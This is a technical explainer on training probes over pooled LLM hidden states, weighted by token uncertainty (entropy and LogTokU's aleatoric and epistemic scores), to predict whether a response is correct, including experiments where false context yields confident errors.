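# Pooling hidden states over uncertain tokens to predict whether a language model's response is reliable

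## From a generated response to a reliability score

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, answer questions by producing text one small piece at a time. Some answers are wrong, and these tend to be as fluent as the right ones, so a reader has little in the text to tell them apart. Researchers call such output hallucination or, less often, confabulation. One line of research therefore trains a small classifier, called a probe, to predict whether an answer is correct from the numbers the model computes while generating it. Training the probe does not change the language model.

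Probes for truthfulness go back to Azaria and Mitchell (2023), who trained a classifier on a model's internal activations to predict whether a statement was true in *The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying*. In *Can LLMs Detect Their Confabulations?*, Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2026) used the model's uncertainty at each token to select which activations to use, then trained the probe on the average of the selected activations. Averaging over the whole response or using only the last token's activations requires no uncertainty scores, so selecting tokens this way is worthwhile only if it predicts reliability better than these simpler methods.

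The main alternative to probing a model's activations is to generate several answers to the same question and check whether they agree. Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski (2026), in *Grounding Probes*, put the computation this takes at five to ten times that of generating once. Probing needs only a single generation, and the model has to compute the activations anyway. However, outsiders can't probe a model served through a closed interface, because the company doesn't release its activations. Rathmayr and colleagues instead pass the finished answer through a second, open model and probe that one. This method needs only the text, but it measures the uncertainty of a model that didn't write the answer.

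### Tokens, logits and probabilities

A token is the unit of text a model generates, a word or part of one, drawn from a fixed vocabulary. At each step the model takes the prompt and everything it has generated so far and computes one raw score, a logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For logits a₁, a₂ and so on, the probability of candidate i is

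pᵢ = exp(aᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(aⱼ)

With only three candidate tokens and logits of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The model either takes the most probable token or draws one at random according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats the process. It stops when it generates an end-of-sequence (EOS) token.

The generation loop never revises earlier tokens. Azaria and Mitchell give the example of a sentence that begins "Pluto is the smallest". Each word was plausible when it was generated, since Pluto was once considered the smallest planet, but there are few true ways to finish the sentence. A 2023 version of GPT-4 completed it with "dwarf planet in our solar system", which is false. If errors often start at one such point, the tokens around it might be more useful for predicting reliability than the rest, which is roughly the intuition behind choosing tokens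 by uncertainty.

Two standard scores measure uncertainty from the probabilities. Token entropy, −Σ pᵢ log pᵢ, measures how widely the probability is spread over the candidates before the model picks one. In the example it is 0.83 (with natural logarithms), against a maximum of 1.10 if all three were equally likely. Surprisal is −log p for the token the model then generates, which is 0.41 for the first candidate and 2.41 for the third.

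Both scores ignore the overall size of the logits. Adding 10 to every logit in the example doesn't change the probabilities, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. For this reason, epistemic uncertainty, the score Zhou and colleagues used to choose tokens, is computed from the raw logits. It is high when the sum of the largest logits is small.

### Hidden states

A language model passes its input through a stack of layers to compute the logits. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) describes how the model represents each token as a vector, a list of d numbers, and how each layer adds two updates to it. One comes from attention, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and the other comes from a feed-forward network, which transforms each token's vector separately. The vector after a given layer is the token's hidden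 state at that layer. After the last layer, the model normalises the vector and multiplies it by a large matrix to get the logits for the next token.

A language model computes the logits for a token at the position before it, but computes the token's own hidden state only after receiving that token as input. A method that pairs a token's uncertainty with a hidden state therefore either combines values from two consecutive steps or uses the hidden state from the earlier position. The notation hₜ, for the hidden state of token t, could refer to the hidden state at either position.

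For a response of T tokens, the hidden states at one layer form a d × T matrix, where d is the length of each hidden state vector. The models that Azaria and Mitchell probed had 32 layers and a d of 4,096, so a 20-token answer produces 81,920 numbers at one layer and about 2.6 million across all layers. Researchers usually pick one layer by trial. Azaria and Mitchell tried several from the middle upward because they expected the last layer to focus mostly on predicting the next token and the earliest layers on low-level features of the text.

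The number of tokens, T, varies between responses, but a simple classifier needs the same number of inputs every time. One solution is to cut every response to a fixed length. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) does this in one comparison, keeping the last 20 tokens and padding shorter responses with zeros. But a classifier with a separate weight for every number in those 20 hidden states would have to learn tens of thousands of weights, and would have to learn the same pattern separately for each position. Pooling avoids both problems by combining the hidden states into a single vector of length d.

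### Pooling as a weighted sum

The methods share four steps. They score each token, use the scores to select or weight tokens, pool the hidden states, and classify the result. One formula covers the pooling:

z = Σₜ wₜhₜ

Here hₜ is the hidden state of token t, wₜ is its weight, and z is the pooled vector. The weights are zero or positive and add up to 1, so z is a weighted average. *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)* (Wang, Isola and Cheung, 2026) compares the two simplest choices, neither of which needs an uncertainty score. Last-token pooling puts all the weight on the final token, and mean pooling gives each of the T tokens a weight of 1/T.

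The final token's hidden state can draw on every earlier token through attention, so it may already summarise the response. Mean pooling doesn't require the model to have gathered this information at one token, but averaging can dilute a strong signal at one token if the other forty are neutral. Top-k pooling gives weight 1/k to each of the k most uncertain tokens and drops the others. Softmax-weighted pooling keeps every token but gives more weight to the uncertain ones, making the weight wₜ proportional to exp(uₜ/τ), where uₜ is the token's uncertainty and τ is the temperature. A very small τ puts nearly all the weight on the single most uncertain token, and as τ grows the result approaches the plain mean.

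Some methods instead learn the weights from labelled examples. An attention probe, for example, replaces uₜ with a trained function of the hidden state. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025) tested this probe alongside simpler poolings in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*. Element-wise max pooling does not fit the formula because it takes the largest value in each of the d coordinates separately, so one coordinate of z may come from the second token and the next from the ninth.

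The last step is usually logistic regression, which computes

P(reliable) = σ(β·z + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ)

Here, a response is reliable if it is judged correct. The vector β holds one weight per coordinate, b is a constant, and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Training adjusts β and b to make the known labels as probable as possible.

Because the token weights add up to 1, β·z + b equals Σₜ wₜ(β·hₜ + b). Pooling the hidden states and then scoring the result therefore gives the same number as scoring each token and averaging the scores with the same weights, as long as σ is applied last. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) uses the second order for its mean pooling. For a given β, choosing tokens by uncertainty only changes how much each token's score counts. This can help if the scores of uncertain tokens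 separate right answers from wrong ones better than the scores of other tokens do, but otherwise it discards information.

### A worked example

Suppose a model is asked for the capital of Australia, which is Canberra, and answers "The capital is Sydney." In this example, the response has five tokens, counting the full stop, and each hidden state has three numbers instead of thousands. The probe has β = (1, −1, 0.5) and b = 0.5.

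| Token | Hidden state | Uncertainty | Token's own score, β·h + b |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | (2, 0, 1) | 0.3 | 3.0 |
| capital | (1, 1, 0) | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| is | (2, 1, 1) | 0.4 | 2.0 |
| Sydney | (0, 3, −1) | 0.9 | −3.0 |
| . | (0, 0, −1) | 0.2 | 0.0 |

The two most uncertain tokens are "Sydney" and "is". The mean of their hidden states is (1, 2, 0), so β·z + b = 1 − 2 + 0 + 0.5 = −0.5, and the predicted probability that the response is reliable is σ(−0.5) ≈ 0.38. The mean over all five tokens is (1, 1, 0), which gives +0.5 and a probability of 0.62. The same probe therefore leans towards "unreliable" with the two-token mean and "reliable" with the five-token mean.

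| Pooling | Pooled vector z | P(reliable) |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | (0, 0, −1) | 0.50 |
| Mean of all five | (1, 1, 0) | 0.62 |
| Mean of the top two | (1, 2, 0) | 0.38 |
| Softmax-weighted, τ = 1 | (0.89, 1.31, −0.11) | 0.51 |

The example is built to favor top-two pooling because it puts the evidence of error at the most uncertain token. If "Sydney" had had low uncertainty, top-two pooling would have dropped the one token that mattered. Holding β fixed also puts the mean at a disadvantage. In practice, each pooling rule gets its own trained probe, and a probe trained on means can learn larger weights to make up for the dilution. But it can't enlarge the signal from "Sydney" without also enlarging whatever the other four tokens contribute along the same direction. How much selection gains over the mean depends on how noisy those other tokens are, which can only be determined by experiment.

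### Where the labels come from

The probe is trained on responses already labelled correct or incorrect. To get these labels, researchers usually have the language model answer questions that come with reference answers, and a judge compares each response with the reference. Zhou and colleagues used another language model, GPT-4.1 mini, as the judge. They prompted it to return 1 if the response matched the key information in the reference and 0 if the response was factually wrong, off-topic or misleading. They then trained logistic regression probes on 70% of the labelled data and tested them on the other 30%.

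Labeling responses with a judge model is cheap, but a probe trained on those labels can learn the judge's mistakes. Zhou and colleagues rely on earlier research that found judge models' verdicts close to human ones. McKenzie and colleagues used GPT-4o to label conversations as high-stakes or low-stakes, checked some of the labels by hand, and found high agreement. Rathmayr and colleagues trained on 15,090 responses in which human annotators had marked the exact passages that a source text didn't support. They labeled a whole response unsupported if any passage was, so a response with one unsupported clause got the same label as one that was unsupported throughout.

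Even a small classifier can memorise a training set of that size when d is in the thousands. Rathmayr and colleagues reduced this risk by compressing each pooled vector to 512 numbers before training. Testing the probe on responses it hasn't seen is the minimum safeguard.

### Measuring a detector with AUROC

The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that the detector gives a randomly chosen correct response a higher score than a randomly chosen incorrect one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

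Suppose a probe gives three correct responses scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and two incorrect ones 0.6 and 0.2. There are six ways to pair a correct response with an incorrect one. The correct response scores higher in all of them except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 5/6, or about 0.83. A tie would count as half. Halving every score would not change the AUROC, because it depends only on the order of the scores.

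Unlike AUROC, accuracy depends on a threshold. If every score above 0.5 counts as "reliable", the same probe gets three of the five responses right. With a threshold of 0.3, it gets four right. Bajwa and Poesio prefer AUROC because no single threshold suits detectors whose scores are on different scales. But using a detector still requires choosing a threshold, and a higher AUROC doesn't guarantee better decisions at that threshold. Rathmayr and colleagues' best probe had a higher AUROC than a detector that uses only the text, but did worse when both used a threshold of 0.5.

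## Scoring tokens by the evidence in their logits

Token entropy is high whenever a model has several plausible ways to continue, even if all of them are correct. In *Estimating LLM Uncertainty with Logits*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked LLaMA-2 to name a US president. The most probable first token of the name had a probability of only 0.377, because many other names would also have been right. When asked about the future of the universe, which physicists haven't settled, the same model gave one hypothesis with high probability, so a score based only on probability would rate that answer as more reliable than the president's name.

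Ma and colleagues concluded that a second score was needed to measure the model's total support for its candidate tokens. Their method, LogTokU (logits-induced token uncertainty), computes an aleatoric and an epistemic uncertainty for each token from the raw logits. Zhou and colleagues adopted both formulas.

### Evidence and the Dirichlet distribution

The formulas come from work on image classification. Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir (2018), in *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty*, trained networks to output an amount of evidence for each class instead of a probability. The evidence for class k, written eₖ, is zero or positive. Adding 1 to each value gives the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution:

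αₖ = eₖ + 1, S = Σₖ αₖ

A Dirichlet distribution is a distribution over possible sets of probabilities. It gives class k an average probability of αₖ/S, and it concentrates more tightly around those averages as S grows. Sensoy and colleagues define uncertainty as u = K/S, where K is the number of classes. With no evidence, every αₖ is 1 and u is 1. If there are ten classes, with 40 units of evidence for one and none for the others, S is 50 and u is 0.2.

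This separates how evenly the evidence is divided among the classes from how much evidence there is. Three classes with one unit of evidence each have average probabilities of 1/3 and u = 3/6 = 0.5. With 1,000 units each, the average probabilities are still 1/3, but u is about 0.001.

Sensoy and colleagues' networks learn what counts as evidence during training. They replace the final softmax with ReLU, which turns negative outputs into zero, and add a penalty to the loss for evidence that supports wrong classes. The penalty pushes the total evidence towards zero on images the network can't classify. When they gradually rotated an image of the digit 1, an ordinary softmax network classified it as a 2 with high probability between 60 and 100 degrees. The evidential network's uncertainty rose sharply from about 50 degrees.

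### From the largest logits to AU and EU

LogTokU applies the same idea to an ordinary language model, without the special training. It treats the logits themselves as evidence. Most tokens in the vocabulary have very low logits at any given step, and Ma and colleagues discard these as noise. They keep only the K largest, α₁ to α_K, and add them up to get α₀. Epistemic uncertainty is then

EU = K / Σₖ (αₖ + 1)

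This is Sensoy and colleagues' u with logits in place of learned evidence. Apart from the added 1, it is the reciprocal of the average top logit. Aleatoric uncertainty is

AU = −Σₖ (αₖ/α₀) · (ψ(αₖ + 1) − ψ(α₀ + 1))

The digamma function ψ is the derivative of the logarithm of the gamma function. For large x, ψ(x + 1) is close to log x, so AU is roughly the entropy of the shares αₖ/α₀. Exactly, AU is the average entropy of probabilities drawn from a Dirichlet distribution with parameters α₁ to α_K. The two formulas are slightly inconsistent, because the EU formula treats the logits as evidence and adds 1 to get the parameters, while the AU formula uses the logits directly as parameters. The difference hardly matters for logits of 20 or 30.

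### Four kinds of token

Each score can be high or low, which gives four combinations. Ma and colleagues illustrate them with tokens from LLaMA-2's answer to a medical question.

| AU | EU | Ma and colleagues' interpretation | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | The model lacks knowledge and has no clear favorite | "Chromium", recommended for diabetes |
| Low | High | The model lacks knowledge, but one candidate stands out | "Glucomannan", repeated from earlier in the answer |
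| Low | Low | The model has strong evidence for one token | "has been" |
| High | Low | The model has strong evidence for several tokens | A comma |

Entropy would rate the comma as uncertain and the repeated drug name as fairly safe. Ma and colleagues consider this backwards, because many words could replace the comma without making the answer false, while the drug name rests on little evidence.

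They trace the problem to training. If one training example continues a sentence with "Barack" and another continues it with "George", each lowers the probability of the other's answer. A low probability may therefore just mean that the training data contained many right answers. They also compare a question that appears 3 times in training with one that appears 3,000 times, where both have the same three answers. They expect much larger logits for the second question, even though the probabilities may be identical.

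In their most direct test of EU, six LLaMA models had to label the emotion in a tweet and decide whether to add a second label. A correct second label earned a point, and a wrong one could lose a point. Adding the second label only when EU was low scored 86.2% on the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2, against 74.9% for the best rival rule, which used entropy. EU also beat entropy on the other five models, though by as little as 1.6 percentage points. So the size of the logits seems to carry some useful information, at least in comparisons of the same position in near-identical prompts.

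### The president example

Zhou and colleagues introduce the idea by asking Qwen2.5-7B "Who is the president of the United States?" under three conditions. Without context, the model answered "Joe Biden", which was correct when it was trained. With a false statement that "Oliver Trump" had won the 2024 election, it answered "Oliver Trump". With a neutral prompt to think about who had won, it replied that it didn't know.

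They show five logits for the first token of each answer:

- **No context:** "Joe" 30.62, "The" 25.87, "Joseph" 25.75, "Jo" 20.35, "Donald" 4.56
- **Misleading context:** "Ol" 45.28, "Oliver" 32.04, "According" 30.40, "Trump" 28.60, "The" 8.33
- **Neutral context:** "I" 23.25, "Don" 21.00, "You" 19.75, "Not" 19.00, "None" 10.46

Without context the logits add up to 107.15, so EU = 5/(107.15 + 5) ≈ 0.045. The table gives the same calculation for the other two cases, along with AU and the softmax results, treating the five tokens as the only candidates.

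| Context | EU | AU | Probability of the top token | Token entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.045 | 1.48 | 0.984 | 0.09 |
| Misleading | 0.033 | 1.50 | 0.999998 | 0.00003 |
| Neutral | 0.051 | 1.56 | 0.870 | 0.49 |

EU is lowest for the false answer. Zhou and colleagues interpret the higher logits as a sign of overconfidence, and they later test this pattern on thousands of questions. In this example, however, the softmax probabilities put the three cases in the same order and separate them far more clearly. The example therefore shows that a model can be confidently wrong, but not that EU detects something that entropy misses.

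The fifth logit in each list is also much lower than the fourth, which is odd if the five are the largest in a vocabulary of many thousands. Leaving it out (K = 4) changes the EU values to 0.038, 0.029 and 0.046, in the same order.

Under the misleading context, the model is almost certain to generate "Ol", yet AU is slightly higher than without context. This is because AU divides each logit by the total, which gives "Ol" a share of only 31%, while softmax exponentiates the logits first. AU is therefore a poor measure of how uncertain the model is between candidate tokens.

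*Plug-in Losses for Evidential Deep Learning* (2026) describes another way to convert logits to evidence that avoids this mismatch. It sets αₖ = exp(aₖ), where aₖ is the logit, so the mean probabilities of the Dirichlet distribution equal the softmax probabilities. Nothing in an ordinary language model determines which of the two conversions is right.

### Whether the size of the logits means anything

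Adding 10 to every logit in the no-context case leaves the probabilities unchanged but lowers EU from 0.045 to 0.031, below the value for the misleading context. Subtracting 30 from every logit also leaves the probabilities unchanged, but then only "Joe" has a positive logit (0.62). Dirichlet parameters must be positive, so the formulas no longer apply. If negative logits count as zero evidence, EU rises to 0.89. The exponential conversion has the same weakness, since adding 10 to every logit multiplies all the evidence by about 22,000.

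Other researchers treat the overall level of the logits as arbitrary. *I May Not Have Articulated Myself Clearly* (2026) looks for signs of failing reasoning in how the logits change from step to step, and it subtracts the average logit over the vocabulary before comparing two steps.

Ma and colleagues raise this objection themselves, noting that logits of 20 and 18 give the same probabilities, 0.88 and 0.12, as logits of 30 and 28. They answer that training limits the scale of the logits. They rewrite cross-entropy, the standard training loss, as the sum of an evidential loss and a remainder they call a logits constrainer.

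The algebra is correct, but it doesn't support the conclusion. If the first token is the right one, logits of 20 and 18 give an evidential part of 0.644 and a remainder of −0.517, while logits of 30 and 28 give 0.660 and −0.533. Both sums are 0.127 because the total is still the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which doesn't change when the same amount is added to every logit. Minimizing the loss therefore doesn't favor either pair of logits.

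They also offer a proof that training increases the total of the largest logits. In a single step, gradient descent raises the correct token's logit by η(1 − p), where p is its probability and η is the learning rate, and lowers every other token's logit by η times that token's probability. If the correct token is among the top K, their total can't fall. But the increases and decreases cancel over the whole vocabulary, so the average logit doesn't change and the top logits gain only what the rest lose. The proof also assumes that training can adjust each logit separately, whereas a real model computes all of them from shared weights.

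If the average logit stayed fixed at every step of generation, the full set of probabilities would determine the logits exactly, so softmax would not destroy any information. EU would then measure how far the top candidates' logits are above the vocabulary average. Entropy barely reflects this distance because almost all tokens in the vocabulary have negligible probability. EU could still be useful, but it would not measure any evidence strength that is missing from the probabilities.

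The comparison between 3 and 3,000 training examples has a similar problem. If three answers are equally common, the training updates to their logits cancel out once the model gives each a probability of 1/3. Further examples keep lowering the logits of the rest of the vocabulary, by smaller and smaller amounts, but the evidence doesn't grow in proportion to the number of examples.

An EU of 0.04 may not mean the same thing in two different models, so a threshold chosen for one may not work for the other.

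Shifting all of a model's logits by the same constant at every step doesn't change the tokens' ranking by EU, but a shift that varies between steps can. The matrix that turns the final hidden state into logits has one row per vocabulary token. Adding the same vector to every row would shift all the logits at one step by the same amount, and that amount would differ from step to step. The altered model would generate the same text with the same probabilities, but EU could pick out different tokens. How much this matters in trained models would have to be measured. Zhou and colleagues' probe is less affected by this than a fixed threshold would be, because it uses EU only to rank tokens within a response.

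Later work has mostly built on the idea of evidence in language models instead of settling this question. *Estimating the Black-box LLM Uncertainty with Distribution-Aligned Adversarial Distillation* (2026) applies LogTokU's interpretation of logits to closed models by having an open proxy model reproduce the response and using the proxy's logits. Ma and colleagues, however, warn that LogTokU doesn't work on distilled models, because learning to imitate a larger model's probabilities doesn't preserve the scale of the logits.

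*Toward Efficient Uncertainty in LLMs through Evidential Knowledge Distillation* (2025) is closer to Sensoy and colleagues' original approach. It trains a smaller language model to output the parameters of a Dirichlet distribution, so the model learns to produce the amount of evidence. It also trains a version with an ordinary softmax output for comparison and concludes that this version can't separate aleatoric from epistemic uncertainty.

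### Combining token scores into a response score

LogTokU can also score a whole response without a probe. Ma and colleagues define the reliability of a token as

R = 1 / (AU · EU)

and the reliability of a response as the average R of its k least reliable tokens. This is top-k pooling again, but each token contributes one number instead of a hidden state. The method needs no labelled examples, which is an advantage over a probe. But two tokens with the same AU and EU are interchangeable, whatever the model was writing about, while a probe can still tell them apart by their hidden states.

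The score multiplies the two uncertainties, so a token counts as clearly unreliable only when both are high. A token with low AU and high EU, such as the repeated drug name, counts as reliable. Ma and colleagues say this explicitly, although they had earlier criticised probability-based methods for trusting this kind of token.

Taking the reciprocal also lets a fairly safe token make up for a very uncertain one. Suppose AU · EU is 0.10 and 0.02 for the two selected tokens of one response, and 0.04 for both tokens of another. The average reliabilities are 30 and 25, so the first response looks safer even though it contains the most uncertain token. Averaging −AU · EU instead selects the same tokens but gives −0.06 and −0.04, which reverses the order.

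Ma and colleagues tested the response score on TruthfulQA, whose questions tend to draw out common misconceptions. They counted an answer as correct if its similarity to the reference scored above 0.5 on BLEURT, an automatic measure of text similarity. LogTokU had an AUROC between 0.70 and 0.80 on six LLaMA models, which was 0.02 to 0.07 higher than entropy with the same kind of pooling. Methods that compare ten sampled answers did worse, at 0.41 to 0.63.

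The number of tokens made a large difference. These are the AUROCs for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2:

| Tokens averaged | Entropy | LogTokU |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.566 | 0.657 |
| 5 | 0.559 | 0.670 |
| 10 | 0.623 | 0.738 |
| 25 | 0.725 | 0.798 |
| All | 0.688 | 0.691 |

Using only the 25 least reliable tokens raised LogTokU's AUROC by 0.107 compared with averaging all tokens, the clearest sign so far that selection can help. But using only the single least reliable token did worse than the plain average, so the evidence of an error doesn't seem to be confined to one token. With all tokens included, LogTokU was barely better than entropy. The main comparison uses the result for 25 tokens, which was the best of the seven settings tried on this model.

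The results also depend on how the answers are labeled. When a language model instead of BLEURT judged the answers, LogTokU's AUROC on the same LLaMA-2 model fell from 0.80 to 0.62. LogTokU beat entropy by 0.004 to 0.058 across the six models, and a sampling method matched it on the largest LLaMA-2 model. Zhou and colleagues included LogTokU as a baseline in their experiment, where its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.79.

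Pooling the least reliable tokens also works with scores that don't measure the evidence in the logits. In *Grounding or Guessing?*, Hamidullah, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) studied systems that translate sign language videos into text and sometimes produce fluent sentences that the video doesn't support. To detect such sentences, they ran the system with the real video, with no video and with the wrong video, always with the same preceding text. For each token, they measured how much its probability depended on the real video, how much the hidden state's direction changed when the video was removed, and how much attention went to the video. A weighted sum of these measurements, passed through σ, gives each token a reliability between 0 and 1.

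They then averaged the lowest 10% of token reliabilities in each sentence, which they call tail-10 pooling. Unlike a fixed k, this selects more tokens from longer sentences. The training labels came from an automatic metric that detects unsupported content words. The table gives the AUROC for detecting sentences with such words in a Chinese and a German dataset. Gloss-based systems, unlike gloss-free ones, learn from written labels for the individual signs.

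| Token score | Chinese, gloss-based | Chinese, gloss-free | German, gloss-based | German, gloss-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use of the video | 0.803 | 0.951 | 0.827 | 0.918 |
| Probability | 0.647 | 0.953 | 0.618 | 0.926 |
| Entropy | 0.729 | 0.958 | 0.639 | 0.871 |
| Combined | 0.865 | 0.963 | 0.899 | 0.940 |

The video score was much better than probability or entropy for the gloss-based systems, but had no consistent advantage for the gloss-free ones. Combining it with the text-based scores worked best in all four cases. Hamidullah and colleagues applied the same tail-10 pooling to every score, so these differences come from what they measured at each token. The comparison doesn't show how much the pooling contributed.

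## When misleading context makes wrong answers look certain

In the president example, EU was lowest for the false answer that Qwen2.5-7B took from its prompt. Many chatbots use retrieval-augmented generation, meaning they search a document collection and add the passages they find to the prompt. If a passage is false and the model becomes less uncertain when it repeats the error, an uncertainty score will make the answer look reliable. Zhou and colleagues looked for this pattern in a larger experiment.

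### The context experiment

To study misleading context, Zhou and colleagues sampled 2,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several passages, and 1,000 from Natural Questions, a set of queries people typed into Google. Both datasets come with supporting passages, and the researchers had GPT-4.1 mini write plausible but false ones. They then compared answers given without context, with correct context and with false context. They tested Qwen2.5-7B, Google's Gemma3-12B and Fanar1-9b, which specialises in Arabic.

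Each model generated 15 responses per question in each condition, choosing tokens at random according to their probabilities. GPT-4.1 mini judged every response against the reference answer, and the share judged correct is the question's correctness ratio. A question is "mostly correct" if the ratio is above 0.6 (at least ten correct responses) and "mostly wrong" if it is below 0.4 (at most five). Questions with six to nine correct responses belong to neither group.

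Chance alone would rarely move a question from mostly correct to mostly wrong. Suppose a model gets a question right half the time, with or without context. It has about a 15% chance of at least ten right answers in one condition and the same chance of at most five in the other, so both would happen only about 2% of the time.

Without context, the correctness ratios were widely spread. With correct context, most were close to 1. With false context, most were close to 0, meaning the models answered those questions wrong almost every time.

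Some of this effect may come from the instructions. Zhou and colleagues asked for a direct, concise answer when there was no context. When there was context, they told the model to use only facts from the sources and to say so if the sources were insufficient. A model that repeats a false passage is therefore following its instructions.

In *MisleadQA*, Wang, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave six open-weight models 959 multiple-choice questions without telling them how to use the context. When a model had answered correctly without context, a false passage made it switch to the planted answer 75.4% of the time. Adding a correct passage reduced this rate to 21.0% overall. The rate was 38.1% when the false passage came first and 3.9% when the correct one did.

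A misleading passage can be entirely true, in which case checking it for false claims would find nothing. For a question about California's minimum wage in 2015, for example, the passage could correctly state the figure for 2016. True statements about the wrong time, place or entity made the models switch to the planted answer 29.3% of the time.

Zhou and colleagues give two accounts of how they made their false passages. According to the main text, GPT-4.1 mini rewrote the original passages. According to the appendix, it invented short passages from the question and answer, and only for questions that the model consistently got right without context. If the second account is correct, the true and false passages may also have differed in length and style.

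### Uncertainty in the most certain tokens

To see how uncertainty changed, Zhou and colleagues looked at error-shifting questions, which move between mostly correct and mostly wrong when the model receives context. Some went from mostly wrong to mostly correct with a true passage, which suggests that the model lacked the knowledge but could use the passage. Others went from mostly correct without context to mostly wrong with a false passage.

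Zhou and colleagues measured each response by its lower-bound EU, the average of its K smallest token EU values. For four tokens with EU values of 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.09 and K = 2, the lower bound is 0.025 and the upper bound, the average of the K largest values, is 0.065. They also tried AU and a combined reliability score, but found lower-bound EU with K = 10 the most indicative. Because they chose this measure after comparing several, their main plots probably show the pattern at its clearest.

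The experiment also covered gpt-oss-20B, an open model from OpenAI, but only on Natural Questions. The table shows how the distribution of lower-bound EU changed for each model.

| Model | Wrong to correct, true context | Correct to wrong, false context |
|---|---|---|
| Fanar1-9b | Lower, but still fairly flat | Slightly lower and much narrower |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Much lower | Lower and narrower |
| Gemma3-12B | Much lower | Lowest and narrowest of the first three models |
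| gpt-oss-20B | Lower and narrower | About the same, but narrower |

EU should rise when a passage contradicts what the model learned in training, but it fell in the three main models, most of all in Gemma3-12B. EU was steadier in gpt-oss-20B, which Zhou and colleagues interpret as better calibration (a closer match between confidence and accuracy). But gpt-oss-20B went from mostly right to mostly wrong on these questions, so its EU should have risen too.

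Zhou and colleagues show these changes only as density plots, without averages, so their size is hard to judge. Response length could also explain part of the drop. When the prompt included context, Zhou and colleagues asked the model to cite its source and allowed up to 15 words. Without context, they asked only for a concise answer. If half the tokens in every response had an EU of 0.03 and the other half 0.07, a four-token answer would have a lower bound of 0.05, because the average covers every token when there are fewer than ten. A 20-token answer would have ten tokens at 0.03, so its lower bound would be 0.03, even though the mix of certain and uncertain tokens is the same.

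Comparing responses of equal length, or measuring EU only on the exact-answer tokens, would remove this problem. But even if length explains the whole drop, EU gave no warning when false context led the models to wrong answers.

The wording of an answer may not show that it is unreliable either. In *Conflicting Needles in a Haystack*, Kurfali and Östling placed three mutually exclusive statements in long documents. Models almost never signalled uncertainty about the contradiction. They confidently chose one answer and consistently favoured repeated statements.

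### Consequences for choosing tokens

Since EU falls both when a true passage corrects an answer and when a false one makes it wrong, a low EU may only mean that the model is following the passage. A detector that accepts every response with low EU would accept many of the errors caused by false passages. Zhou and colleagues don't report an AUROC for EU on answers given with context, so their experiment doesn't show how many of these errors the detector would miss.

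The effect on token selection is less clear, because false context changes which tokens are selected only if it changes how they rank within a response. The ranking could change if EU drops most for the words that state the false answer, which the model copies from the passage.

In the earlier example, "The capital is Sydney.", top-two pooling selected "Sydney" and "is" and gave a predicted reliability of 0.38. Suppose the prompt contains a false passage naming Sydney as the capital, and the uncertainty of "Sydney" falls from 0.9 to 0.05. Pooling now selects "is" and "The", the two most uncertain tokens. If the hidden states stay the same, the predicted reliability rises to 0.92, even though the answer is still wrong.

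Mean pooling would still give 0.62. Selecting the two *least* uncertain tokens would give 0.22, but only because the false answer, "Sydney", is now one of them. In practice the hidden states would change too, and might contain a sign of the conflict. We can't tell from lower-bound EU whether real responses behave like this example, because it doesn't identify which tokens became more certain.

### Whether the probe detects these errors

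Zhou and colleagues write in their abstract that their probing method "captures these shifts in model behavior", but they don't report testing the probe on answers given with misleading context. They show the shifts in correctness ratios and EU plots, neither of which involves a probe. Their main probe results come from an experiment on different questions without added context, which they introduce as a study of cases where the model relies only on what it learned in training.

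The claim therefore combines two separate findings. EU fails to flag errors caused by false context, and probes usually predict reliability better than uncertainty scores do when there is no added context. These findings don't show that probes detect the errors that EU misses.

The context experiment already provides most of the data needed for a direct test, since it includes labelled responses to the same questions under different conditions. One could train a probe on answers given without context and test it on answers given with true and false passages. The test would need both kinds of passage, because otherwise a probe could do well just by detecting that the prompt contains a passage.

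A probe trained on answers given without context might well miss errors caused by a false passage. The wrong answers in its training data would mostly come from questions the model couldn't answer reliably, whereas a model that copies a false passage may process it much as it would a true one. Training on answers with false context could help, but only if the model's hidden states differ between copying a false passage and copying a true one.

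Zhou, Medina and Chawla (2025) drew a narrower conclusion in *Uncertainty-Aware LLMs Fail to Flag Misleading Contexts*, presented at the NeurIPS workshop Reliable ML from Unreliable Data. They varied the context in open question answering and computed AU and EU from the logits. Correct context raised accuracy and confidence, while misleading context often led to confident errors. The abstract describes these findings in nearly the same words as the later paper, but makes no claim about a probe. The workshop paper is best read as an earlier report of the context experiment, not an independent replication.

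### Signs of false context inside the model

There is some evidence that a model's internal activations do differ between true and false passages. Liu, Jain and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Microscope*, tested six models on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions with supporting documents. They used GPT-4o to replace the right answer in each document with a plausible wrong one, leaving the rest of the text unchanged. They also tried irrelevant documents taken from other questions. These are the shares of questions each model answered correctly:

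| Model | No context | Correct | False | Irrelevant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3 8B | 0.708 | 0.888 | 0.358 | 0.579 |
| LLaMA-2 13B | 0.591 | 0.833 | 0.340 | 0.516 |
| LLaMA-2 7B | 0.611 | 0.845 | 0.314 | 0.465 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.749 | 0.906 | 0.406 | 0.727 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.558 | 0.856 | 0.332 | 0.488 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.435 | 0.815 | 0.301 | 0.293 |

The models still answered 30% to 41% of questions correctly with false context, while most of Zhou and colleagues' correctness ratios were close to 0. The prompt may explain the difference, since Liu and colleagues told the models to use the context, but not exclusively.

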